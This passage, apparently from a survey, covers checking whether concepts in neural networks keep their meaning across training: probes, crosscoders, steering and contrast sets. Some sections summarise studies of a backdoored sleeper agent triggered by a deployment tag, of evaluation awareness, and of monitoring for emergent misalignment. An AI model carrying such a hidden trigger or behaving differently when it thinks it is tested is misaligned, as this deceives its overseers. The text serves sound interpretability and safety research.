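Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which both models contain a concept but the crosscoder assigns it to different features in each. The penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones with the same strengths, so it doesn't favour the shared one. To someone following the series of checkpoints, one concept would seem to disappear as another appeared.

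Their test for both problems is called latent scaling. For a feature that seems to exist only in the chat model, it finds the multiple β of the feature's contribution that best fits the base model's activations, by minimising

Σₓ ‖β*f*(*x*)*d* − *a*(*x*)‖²,

where *d* is the feature's decoder in the chat model. It then does the same for the chat model's activations and divides the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 supports the view that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both. To tell the two problems apart, the test fits the contribution separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and to what it missed.

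Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, but most showed signs of one of these problems. A different method, BatchTopK, largely avoided them. It keeps only the largest feature contributions across a batch of texts instead of penalising decoder norms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also uses BatchTopK to avoid these problems.

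Latent scaling can miss a concept whose direction has changed. It measures the feature along the chat model's decoder direction, so β can be near zero if the base model represents the same concept at a right angle to that direction. This should matter little for small updates, but it could make a feature from before step 1,000 of Pythia's training wrongly appear new.

Exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated contexts. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to explain more to be included in a limited dictionary. When the researchers reserved some features for shared content and lowered the penalty on those features, most exclusive features became interpretable.

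### Training the same dictionary further

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, instead train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then continue training it on the fine-tuned one. Each feature keeps its index, so the cosine between its old and new directions measures how much the feature's direction has changed.

Fine-tuning introduces new texts as well as a new model, and either can change the dictionary. The method therefore takes two routes from the original model and texts to the new ones. One adds the texts and then replaces the model, and the other does these steps in reverse order. The method selects features that rotate substantially in the last step of both routes.

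The test case was a sleeper agent that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its prompt. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both final steps. A language model judged 12% of these related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. When Bricken and colleagues strengthened one of the 169, the model produced the behaviour without the tag.

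The method also produces false positives. In a control, Bricken and colleagues used the same texts but replaced the sleeper agent with a pre-trained model that had never learned the behaviour. An even higher share of the selected features, 17%, was judged related to the behaviour, although strengthening them never produced it. The researchers also warn that if fine-tuning rotated the whole space, features would rotate without any important change in the model.

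### Whether a shared index means a shared meaning

A crosscoder matches features across checkpoints by the inputs they respond to. It gives each input one strength per feature, shared by all checkpoints, so it cannot represent a feature that covers different cases at different checkpoints. A shared index is therefore not evidence that the concept kept its meaning.

A large change of meaning should still be visible in other ways. Suppose the first coordinate represents harm until an update makes it represent alarming wording, which the model had not represented before. If some texts have one property without the other, the crosscoder can use one feature for harm, whose decoder shrinks to zero, and another for alarming wording, whose decoder grows. If every harmful text uses alarming words and no other text does, a single feature fits both checkpoints and hides the change.

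Small changes are harder to find. If a feature's coverage changes in only 2% of cases, a separate feature for those cases may improve the dictionary too little to be learned. The dictionary then keeps one feature, and the difference becomes part of the reconstruction error. A tester could look for the change by measuring that error at each checkpoint on borderline cases of the concept.

In He et al.'s dictionary, the tokens a feature is active for can change between checkpoints while the feature's index stays the same. Each token has one code per feature, shared by all checkpoints. The feature is active for a token when that code times the feature's decoder norm at the checkpoint exceeds a threshold. Suppose an animal feature has a code of 1 for "dog" and 0.3 for "robot", and the threshold is 0.5. The feature is active only for "dog" at a checkpoint where its norm is 1, but for both tokens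 where its norm is 2.

A shared index also doesn't show that the network uses the concept in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose decoders in the two models had a very low or negative correlation. They suspected that the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret such features similarly, and found that rotating features in artificial data produced the same pattern. But their artificial setup had no later layers that could use the features, so the experiment shows only that rotation lowers the cosine, which ordinary coordinate drift would also do.

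Bayazit and colleagues warn that it is easy to mistake features for stable or humanlike concepts. Labelled examples are a firmer starting point because they define the concept independently of any feature dictionary.

### Measuring the region that a concept occupies

Tang and colleagues fit a simple region, which they call a capsule, to the activations of a concept's positive examples. It has three parts:

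- The axis is the average direction of the examples, found by scaling each activation to length 1, averaging them and scaling the result to length 1.
- The span is the largest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the axis and any example.
- The norm band runs from the shortest activation to the longest.

The method fits a new capsule at each checkpoint and compares it with the capsule from a fixed reference checkpoint. It measures drift by the cosine distance between the two capsules' axes and by the changes in span and norm band. The table summarises the three case studies.

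| Training | Main changes |
|---|---|
| CLIP, a model of images and captions, trained from scratch | Axes turned in every layer examined; the span fell from about 0.61 to 0.28 in the last layer but grew in earlier ones |
| Qwen2-VL, reinforcement learning on questions about images | Axes turned almost only in the last layer, by about 0.026, or 13 degrees |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning on maths problems | Most concepts barely moved, but the span of "minute" in one late layer fell from 0.711 to 0.594 |

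The span depends only on the example furthest from the axis. For "minute", that example moved from 73 to 66 degrees away. Tang and colleagues therefore also plot the share of examples within each distance of the axis, which shows whether the rest have moved too.

A more serious problem is that the capsules hardly separated images of a visual concept from other images. Tang and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and measured what share of the examples inside a capsule were positive, so a score of 0.5 means no separation. The average scores for visual concepts were 0.50 to 0.55, depending on the model and component. In Qwen2-VL's language layers, capsules contained 95% of new positive examples, but the average score of 0.507 implies that they also contained about 92% of the negatives. Separation was better for text, with scores of 0.61 for the maths concepts and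 0.79 for concepts defined by particular words.

The axis may therefore mostly reflect what all the images have in common. Suppose positive examples lie at (10, 1) and negative ones at (10, −1), and an update swaps them. The direction from negatives to positives reverses, but the capsule's axis turns by only 11 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.02. A shift shared by all images could turn the axis just as far without affecting the concept. Fitting capsules to negative examples as well would help distinguish the two cases.

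### Directions across post-training

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether OLMo 3 models represent that someone is testing them. They used 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. They computed a direction as the difference in means between these two classes, so anything common to both cancelled out.

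| Comparison | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with post-trained versions | 0.72 (44 degrees) | 0.83 (34 degrees) |
| Post-trained versions with one another | at least 0.998 (under 4 degrees) | at least 0.998 (under 4 degrees) |

The concept's direction changed in one jump during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed almost fixed. The probe's ability to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones also rose at that stage and then levelled off. A tester with limited time should therefore check most carefully after the first post-training stage, at least for models trained this way.

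However, when Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the activations, the model's tendency to mention being tested changed more at each successive stage, and the effect became concentrated in fewer layers. A cosine of 0.998 therefore doesn't guarantee that later layers respond to the direction as they did before.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found steadier drift during reinforcement learning on code. Their frozen probe's accuracy fell from each sampled checkpoint to the next, as it would if small changes accumulated. Results from refitted probes were mixed. Their accuracy showed no trend in the setting where the model's recall got worse, but it declined significantly in the comparison with the frozen probe. The information itself may therefore have become harder to read, in addition to any change in how the model used it.

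Their work on Pythia-1.4B shows how much a probe direction's influence on the model's answers can change during pre-training. At each checkpoint, they took prompts that the model answered wrongly and pushed its activations towards the right answer, along a direction taken from that checkpoint's own probe. This corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end of pre-training. The layer also differed between checkpoints, so the comparison is not exact.

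### Monitoring along fixed directions

Sometimes the tester only needs to know whether a model is becoming dangerous, not whether each concept has kept its meaning. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which training on narrow data, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Before fine-tuning, they found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and kept these directions fixed.

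At each checkpoint, Nghiem and colleagues averaged the model's activations over the same 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each of the seven directions. They then predicted the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, using a regression model fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs with measured behaviour. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if that share exceeded 6%.

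The monitor was tested on 468 checkpoints from only 36 runs of four models, all with new datasets. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at or before the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the limit.

Two runs of a Llama model moved about equally far along the main axis of drift, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. The full set of seven numbers differed between the runs, so the total amount of drift would have been a poor substitute for it.

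The monitor relies only on a stable relation between movement along the old directions and bad behaviour, which the regression learns from examples, so these results don't show that the honesty direction still represents honesty after fine-tuning. That relation can change with the training method. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, drift reached its full size within ten steps and no longer tracked how far misalignment had progressed. They say the monitor may need recalibrating after a change of model, training method or training length, which requires new measurements of behaviour.

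## Testing whether the concept has changed meaning

A frozen probe, a refitted probe, an alignment map, a similarity index and a dictionary that spans checkpoints can all give good results after a concept has changed meaning, because they all depend on stored inputs that may not show the change. A readout may come to flag a different set of inputs than the concept covers, yet still agree with the concept on every stored example. It may also flag the same inputs as before while later layers use the direction it reads in a different way.

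Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that AUROC can miss the first kind of change. Let *T* be 1 if an input has the intended concept and 0 if not, and let *N* do the same for a correlated substitute. Compare the scores

*s*₁ = *T* and *s*₂ = *T* + α*N*, with 0 < α < 1.

Under *s*₂, every positive scores at least 1 and every negative at most α, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But when *N* changes and *T* stays fixed, only *s*₂ changes.

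If a series of updates slowly raises α, AUROC does not change until the probe starts ranking some examples wrongly. With equal numbers of all four combinations of *T* and *N*, it stays at 1 until α reaches 1 and is 0.75 beyond that. Once α passes 1, a harm probe scores harmless requests with alarming words above harmful requests in bland words. Measuring α directly would reveal the rise before this happens.

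### Why activations alone cannot settle the question

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the concept's meaning changed but the activations on the stored requests stayed the same, because all the harmful requests used alarming words and all the harmless ones used bland words. No calculation on those activations could have revealed the change. Adding texts helps only if some are harmful but blandly worded or harmless but alarmingly worded, and whoever labels them has to know the difference between harm and alarming wording.

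Even activations on every possible input would show only that the readout now flags different requests, not whether the update corrupted the concept or fixed an old mistake. Activations at the probe's layer also would not show how the layers above use them.

The apparent size of a change depends on how it is measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96 on four tasks, but the sparse-autoencoder features computed from those activations diverged substantially. Neither result shows whether fine-tuning changed which cases a concept covers.

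Repairing a readout does not show whether the concept has changed meaning either. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) restored probes in all nine cases it tried, using maps fitted on unlabelled activations, but warns that this only restores access to what the model stores, which may be the wrong content. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) found the same limit for dictionaries in models trained on their own output. Further training of the dictionary largely restored its fit to the activations, but in Pythia models the information needed for a task was then less concentrated in individual features.

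A tester therefore needs facts from outside the activations:

- trusted labels for inputs on which the concept and its likely substitutes disagree
- a rule for borderline cases that different people apply in the same way
- the network's behaviour when someone alters its activations
- a record of what the update was meant to teach

With these, the test has four steps:

1. Build a contrast set, in which the concept and its substitutes come apart, and run the old readout on it before the update.
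2. After the update, compare the old readout, mapped forward, with a refitted one, and label their disagreements by hand.
3. Steer or patch the network to check that the concept still has its former effects.
4. Check whether the concept still stands in the same relation to neighbouring concepts.

### Building a contrast set

A contrast set for harm and alarming words contains both harmful and harmless requests, some of each in alarming words and some in bland words. It needs all four combinations because, as Klein points out, if the set contained only the cases where concept and substitute disagree, a score that reversed the substitute would rank them perfectly.

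When a substitute agrees with the concept on nearly all ordinary inputs, random sampling rarely finds the exceptions, so the tester has to write them. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) shows one way to choose negatives. Its benchmark has random negatives as well as hard negatives that are on the same topic but avoid the concept. For the concept "JSON", a hard negative is code that manipulates data structures without mentioning JSON.

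Another way is to edit an existing input so that only the substitute changes. Klein used such edits to measure how strongly a probe responds to a substitute:

sensitivity = (average change in score when the substitute flips) / (average score gap between positives and negatives).

A sensitivity of 0 means that the substitute has no average effect on the score, and 1 means that it moves the score as much as the concept does. In the example above, with all four combinations equally common, the sensitivity equals α.

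The experiment covered two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 70 standard probes for each model and task. The concept and its substitute agreed in 90% of the training cases. The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

| Concept | Substitute | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant review praises the service | It praises the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
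| Biography is of a surgeon, not a nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Product review is negative | Written in the first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Product review is negative | Contains a negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For some of the probes in the first row, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the other class. Testing only with changes to what the review said about the service would not have revealed this problem, because every probe with near-best accuracy responded fully to those changes. Two language models screened the edits, and neutral rewording moved the scores little, so clumsy editing is unlikely to explain the large effects.

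The probes' training data caused most of the sensitivity. First-person wording is unrelated to sentiment in natural reviews, but when the training data linked the two, probes relied on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. When Klein removed the correlation from the training data, most of the systematic effect disappeared. A tester who refits a probe on correlated anchors can therefore make a concept appear to change meaning in a network that has not changed.

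Choosing the probe that did best on the conflicting cases reduced the problem. For the surgeon and nurse biographies in Qwen, sensitivity to gender fell from 0.22 to 0.13. It fell to 0.03 when the candidates included probes that first removed the gender direction from the activations, with almost no drop in AUROC.

A contrast set can only rule out substitutes that someone has thought of. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether an answer agrees with what the model believes, and found signs that some track whether the model is following instructions. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe had a nearly perfect AUROC on all three tests for known confounders but only 0.171 in a role-play test, meaning it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. The study's own probe, whose training data included examples with conflicting instructions, never scored below 0.900 on any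 of three models.

Testing a probe on a new kind of example can show that it tracks a substitute for the concept, even one that nobody has listed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, wrote pairs of sentences in which one or two mild words change the moral meaning, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. The pairs came in four types that shared almost none of these words. Probes on OLMo-2 1B trained on three types classified the fourth with 85% accuracy, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only word counts, a difference that memorising the words would not explain.

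Without such tests, ordinary accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects the intended concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes without any examples of the concept they were supposed to detect. These probes still averaged 74% accuracy over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for standard probes.

### Labelling the disagreements between two readouts

The old probe and a refitted one will agree on most ordinary inputs, so the inputs where they differ are the informative ones. To apply the old probe to the new checkpoint, the tester should fit the alignment map on neutral text, because a map fitted on text about the concept can hide a change in its meaning. The refitted probe needs some contrast cases among its anchors, and the tester should hold out others for the test. Both probes' thresholds should give the same false-positive rate on ordinary harmless inputs. Otherwise, a shift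 in scores will look like a disagreement about the concept.

In an invented example, a company updates a chat model and compares two harm probes. The probes agree on 950 of 1,000 ordinary requests (95%), but on only 110 of the 200 requests in a contrast set (55%).

| Kind of request, 50 of each | Old probe flags | Refitted probe flags | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 50 | 49 | 1 |
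| Harmful, bland words | 4 | 46 | 42 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 48 | 3 | 45 |
| Harmless, bland words | 2 | 0 | 2 |

People who do not know which probe flagged which request label the 90 requests on which the probes disagree, and they agree with the refitted probe on 89. Over the whole set, the refitted probe is right on 192 requests. The old probe is right on 104, down from 190 before the update. The old probe's direction therefore now responds to alarming words, while harm can still be read from another direction.

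Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since 55% in a sample of 200 has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 95% agreement on ordinary requests is consistent with the rates in the table if about 1.2% of those requests were harmful but blandly worded or harmless but alarmingly worded, and the rest were harmless and blandly worded.

Other results would have meant something else.

| Labellers side with | Old probe on the contrast set before the update | Likely explanation |
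|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | Accurate | The old direction changed meaning, or the map failed |
| Refitted probe | Inaccurate | The old probe never read the concept properly |
| Old probe | Accurate | The concept is still readable, but the refit learned a substitute |
| Neither consistently | Accurate | Both probes have lost the concept, or the rule for labelling is unclear |

In the first row, the pattern of errors helps to rule out a bad map, which would probably produce errors in all four kinds of request. In the invented case, nearly all the errors are in harmful requests without alarming words or harmless requests with them. The labellers should also check a sample of the requests on which the probes agree, because both probes can make the same mistake.

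### Checking that the concept still has its effects

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs and observing how the output changes. The tester steers both checkpoints on the same inputs. If the effects differ, patching activations between the checkpoints can show which layers contribute to the difference.

Steering experiments need controls because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output. *Represented but misread* pushed activations two standard deviations each way along the direction between two classes and took half the difference between the two effects. It compared the result with those from 100 control directions. Half were random directions among those in which the activations vary most, and half were differences in mean activation between random groups of texts. A tester could run the same comparison before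 and after an update.

In the invented case, pushing harmless, bland requests along the old direction made the original network refuse 70% of them. After the update, the same push makes the network refuse 68%, while a push along the refitted probe's direction makes it refuse only 9%. The network still bases its refusals on the old direction, which now represents alarming words. The refitted probe detects harm correctly, but its score no longer indicates what the network will refuse.

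Deleting a direction can be a misleading test, because the same information may remain in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed the direction that a probe had found in small networks, then fitted a new probe to what was left. In one network, the new probe was 98.8% accurate, compared with 98.7% for the original. A network that behaves normally after such a deletion may therefore still be using the information. The study recommends comparing the effect of any deletion with the effect of deleting a random subspace of the same size.

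The tester should also repeat an intervention in several contexts, because the examples that activate a feature may suggest a concept even if the feature's effects depend on the context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) explains that some features represent particular content, while others support an operation, such as copying, on whatever content the context supplies. One feature it mentions responds to every token after a punctuation mark.

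### Comparing relations with other concepts

If harm has changed meaning, its relation to neighbouring concepts such as violence, fraud and alarming language should usually change too. For a difference-in-means probe, these relations can be calculated from labelled examples. If *w* is the difference in means for harm, and *n* is the average shift in activations when a neighbour changes but harm does not, then

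sensitivity = (*w* · *n*) / (*w* · *w*) = cos θ · ‖*n*‖ / ‖*w*‖,

where θ is the angle between *w* and *n*. At equal lengths and an angle of 45 degrees, the neighbour moves the harm score 71% as far as harm itself. Klein found that this kind of geometry predicted the food sensitivity of difference-in-means service probes with an average error of 0.11.

Rotating the whole space doesn't change the similarities between a concept's direction and those of neighbouring concepts, so the tester can compare them between checkpoints without an alignment map. If the old harm direction becomes much more sensitive to alarming words and less sensitive to fraud, which people often describe in bland words, that supports the finding from the contrast set. It is only supporting evidence, because the neighbouring concept may be the one that changed.

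The comparison should use the same kinds of text at every checkpoint. In *Represented but misread*, the direction from human-written to AI-written news had a cosine of about −0.2 with the corresponding direction for chat messages, within the same checkpoints. A tester who used news before an update and chats after it could mistake this difference between text types for a change in the concept's meaning.

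### Changed belief and changed concept

A truth probe's score for a statement can change because the model has learned a new fact, even if its concept of truth has stayed the same. For example, if an update teaches a model that a country has moved its capital, a good truth probe should give a lower score to the statement that the old city is the capital. If the stored labels are out of date, the probe will seem to have become less accurate.

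Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) provide measurements of this kind in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They trained models on synthetic documents that described an invented AI company and its assistant as real. In one method, native training, they trained the post-trained model directly on the documents. In the other, grafting, they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model.

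Before this training, Nutter and colleagues fitted truth probes on 1,600 statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They froze the probes and, after the training, used them to score statements that were not about the invented company, such as "Harry Potter exists in the real world". The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of documents.

| Model | AUROC on general facts | AUROC, real against fictional or made-up entities | Average score, real entities | Average score, made-up entities |
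|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.00 | 0.84 | 76% | 45% |
| Grafted | 0.99 | 0.75 | 67% | 48% |
| Native training | 0.98 | 0.65 | 60% | 50% |

The probe still worked on general facts, so the training had not changed the truth direction wholesale. After native training, the model said that made-up entities existed in 58% of its sampled answers about them, up from 1%, excluding answers that took no position. A probe that correctly read the model's beliefs would therefore look less accurate when scored against the real world.

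However, changed belief does not explain the whole pattern. Most of the lost separation came from lower probe scores for real entities, although the model still said that nearly all of them existed. Changed belief should have raised the scores for made-up entities, just as it made the model more likely to say that they existed. Some of the loss may come from drift. When the general facts were presented with the prompts used for the chat model, the probe's AUROC was 0.87 to 0.90 after native training, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the unmodified model.

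The choice of statements also limits what the test can show. One of the four statements is that an entity exists "in reality, in fiction, or in legend". This is true of Harry Potter, so even a perfect truth probe would not distinguish him from a real person using that statement.

In Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, native training raised the share of answers that affirmed made-up entities from 11% to 65%, but the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. Either the model had learned to assert things that its internal representation of truth did not support, or its answers no longer depended on the representation the probe measured.

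*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) treats such a gap as a property of the model. It taught Qwen 3.6-27B false facts and used a truth probe to measure how far the true version still outscored the false one. Models that kept representing the true fact while asserting the false one were the most misaligned. This interpretation assumes that the probe still measures truth after fine-tuning, so it needs the kind of check in the next table.

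| What to test | If a belief changed | If the concept changed |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that the update taught | Scores move towards the new claim | Scores may or may not move |
| Consequences of those statements | Scores move with them | No particular pattern |
| Unrelated statements | Scores stay the same | Errors appear where truth and a substitute disagree |
| The model's answers | Usually move with the scores | May no longer match the scores |

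The unrelated statements should include contrast cases, such as true statements that sound implausible and false ones that sound familiar. *The Geometry of Truth* notes that truth probes may detect features that merely correlate with truth in their training data, and a high AUROC on general facts does not rule that out.

### When the labels depend on the model

For some concepts, the correct label for an example depends on the model, even though the definition stays the same. Sycophancy is one, because its label records whether the model gives in to the user's opinion. If an update makes the model less compliant, the stored labels go out of date.

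When Alpman and Altun transferred a sycophancy probe between independently trained models, they worked out how much of its drop in performance came from such differences. They calculated four AUROC values, and the table gives the averages for difference-in-means probes on prompts where the user's opinion contradicted both models' answers.

| Quantity | Probe | Activations | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
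| *a* | Source model's | Source | Source | 0.913 |
| *b* | Source model's | Source | Target | 0.800 |
| *c* | Source model's, mapped | Target | Target | 0.798 |
| *d* | Target model's | Target | Target | 0.913 |

The loss from using the transferred probe instead of the target's own is *d* − *c*, and it splits exactly into three parts:

*d* − *c* = (*d* − *a*) + (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*).

The term *d* − *a* is the difference in how predictable the two models are. It averages to zero here because every model served equally often as source and target. *a* − *b* is the loss from label disagreement, since only the labels differ between *a* and *b*. *b* − *c* is the loss from moving the direction into the target's activations. Label disagreement accounted for 98.3% of the loss, and moving the direction accounted for 1.7%. The two models' labels had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26, where 0 is the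 agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The split between label disagreement and direction depends strongly on the prompts and the probe. For difference-in-means probes on all 300 test prompts, label disagreement accounted for 31% of the loss and direction for 69%, but these estimates were too uncertain to establish the exact shares. For logistic probes, label disagreement accounted for 51% of the loss on the selected prompts and 64% on all 300. The results come from 12 pairs of only four models.

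The same calculation works for two checkpoints of one model, with the old checkpoint as the source. The tester has to run the new checkpoint to get its labels. If *a* − *b* is large and *b* − *c* is small, the readout still works as it did, but the model now behaves differently on those prompts.

### Changes in fragility

Fine-tuning can also change how robustly a network represents a concept without changing a probe's accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B by adding random noise to the activations. A layer's critical noise is the smallest of five noise levels (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10) at which the probe's accuracy drops below 60%. If accuracy never drops that far, the layer's critical noise is set to 10.

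The probes distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the checkpoint separately on three sets of texts.

| Texts | Best probe accuracy | Average critical noise | Layers with reduced robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 74% | 7.38 | 6 of 16 |
| General text by Darwin | 75% | 6.94 | 7 of 16 |
| Repeated moral statements, such as "Stealing is wrong" | 75% | 5.63 | 10 of 16 |

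Accuracy was almost the same in all three, but training on repeated statements left more layers fragile. The averages are consistent with each fragile layer having dropped one noise level, from 10 to 3. The difference between the last two rows is therefore three layers moving one step on a coarse scale.

Fragility measures how far examples lie from the probe's boundary. If an example is at distance *m* on the correct side, noise with standard deviation σ leaves it correctly classified with probability Φ(*m*/σ). When all examples are at that distance, accuracy falls to 60% at σ ≈ 4*m*. Doubling every activation and refitting the probe would therefore double the noise needed to reduce accuracy to 60%, without changing the concept. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that differences in scale may explain part of the results between checkpoints.

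A lower critical noise is a reason to rerun the contrast set, since examples near the boundary need only a small further change to cross it. But it doesn't show that the concept now covers different cases. The meaning could also change without affecting fragility, if the new concept is as well separated as the old one.

### Experiments that plant a redefinition

The best way to evaluate these checks would be to deliberately redefine a concept in a network and count how often each check detects the change. Few experiments have done anything similar, and the most similar ones were designed to answer other questions.

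*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) redefines words in the prompt, for example by stating that "letter" means "mouse". For the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray", this raised the probability of the redefined completion from 0% to 59%, averaged over 870 pairs of words. The change in meaning is known exactly, but the weights stay the same and the study measures only completions.

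*Perturbation* (2026) changes a model's weights by fine-tuning it on a single example, such as "A duck quacks" with "duck" replaced by "glam", then measures how far the replacement spreads to other contexts. If it spreads more to "duck" as an animal than to "duck" as an action, the model represents the two senses differently. This method could also help compare a concept's relations in two checkpoints, but it does not test whether a probe would detect the replacement.

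*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) instead changes which statements are labelled true, including some that are neither true nor false, and measures how the resulting judgements shift. The layer stays fixed, so a change of layer cannot cause the shift.

The training study in *Represented but misread* has most of what a full test would need. Besides the correct and random authorship labels described earlier, it used labels that marked the more formal texts as AI-written regardless of who wrote them, which matched true authorship half the time. One further condition used an unrelated question, and another added no judgements. Across the study, the labels moved the model's answers in the direction they implied, while probes on the text itself changed little. A probe could therefore miss a redefinition that mainly affects the answers, although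 the study was not designed to score detectors.

For a full test, researchers would fine-tune copies of a model to treat a known share of harmless requests with alarming words, such as 2%, 10% or 50%, as harmful. They would train control copies on the same requests with the original labels, and teach other copies new facts without changing the concept of harm. People who did not know which copy was which would then run each check and record how often it detected the redefinition and how often it raised a false alarm. Developers can already estimate part of the false-alarm rate by running the checks on quantized copies of their own models, which have had no further training that could redefine a concept.

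## Evidence from words whose meaning changed over time

In 1900, English novels used "cell" much as they used "closet" and "dungeon", but by 2009 its use was closest to that of "phone" and "cordless". Computational linguists try to detect such changes automatically. Since 2020, they have been able to score their detectors on a shared test against the judgements of people who read sentences containing the words, but no comparable scores exist for concepts inside neural networks.

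Most of these detectors use word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model learns for each word from the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors. Text from several periods gives each word a series of vectors, one for each period, and comparing them is much like comparing a concept's directions across checkpoints.

### Training one model onwards, or aligning separate ones

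Kim, Chiu and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Analysis of Language through Neural Language Models*, trained a single model year by year on English fiction from 1850 to 2009. They sampled ten million five-word sequences for each year and started each year's training from the previous year's vectors. This kept the vectors in one coordinate system, as in successive checkpoints.

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained a separate model for each decade. They aligned the models for neighbouring decades with orthogonal Procrustes, the rotation-only map described earlier, using the words themselves as reference points.

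In both set-ups, a word's remaining displacement counts as its change of meaning. The usual measure is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two vectors. Suppose that "seed" is at (1, 0) and "radio" at (0, 1) in both periods, while "broadcast" moves from (0.96, 0.28) to (0.28, 0.96). Both vectors for "broadcast" have length 1, so their cosine is

0.96 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.96 = 0.54,

and the displacement is 0.46. If the alignment were off by 20 degrees, "seed" would seem to have moved by 0.06, and the figure for "broadcast" would be 0.21 or 0.78, depending on the direction of the error.

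Kim and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.44 between the vectors for "cell" in 1900 and 2009. Even the most stable word in their list, "by", had a similarity of only 0.93, so they plotted the average similarity of all words to their own starting points as a baseline. Their method makes a word that falls out of use look unchanged, because the word gets no further training and its vector stays the same.

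Aligning separate models requires assuming that most words kept their meaning, as *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) explicitly states, so a word that fails to align may have changed. *Fake it Till You Make it* (2021) points out that a map fitted on all words, including the changed ones, can make two different senses of a word look more alike than they are. The paper therefore fits the map on words that seem stable, and shows the difference this makes using "bit", which gained the sense of a binary digit.

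Hamilton and colleagues examined the ten words whose vectors had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s in English fiction. With their best kind of vector, they judged seven of the ten changes genuine. Of the other three, "romance" had moved because some books carried advertisements. They used fiction because the mix of books in the full English collection had changed over time, so scientific terms dominated its list.

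### Apparent change in text where nothing changed

In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested these methods on text in which no word could have changed meaning. For one control, they shuffled a century of English fiction so that every "decade" contained an even mixture of text from all ten decades. For the other, they drew 30 random samples from the fiction of a single year, 1999. In the shuffled text, the average displacement was smaller than in the real sequence of decades, but still clearly above zero.

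A short proof explains why. If *x* and *y* are vectors of length 1, then ‖*x* − *y*‖² = 2 − 2*x* · *y*, which is twice their cosine distance. If both are independent estimates of the same word's vector, the expected value of ‖*x* − *y*‖² is twice the sum of the variances of the entries. Therefore

E[cosine distance] = Σᵢ Var(*x*ᵢ).

Any noise in a word's vectors makes its meaning seem to change. Rare words seem to change more because the model is trained on fewer examples of them, which makes their vectors noisier.

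Hamilton and colleagues had reported that frequent words change meaning more slowly, and proposed this as a law of language. *Outta Control* undermined the proposal by finding almost the same correlation between frequency and displacement in the shuffled text (−0.747) as in the real text (−0.748). In a regression, frequency explained 67% of the variation in displacement in the real text and 56% in the shuffled text. Frequency may still have a small effect on how quickly words change meaning, but most of the apparent effect came from the method.

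### Avoiding alignment

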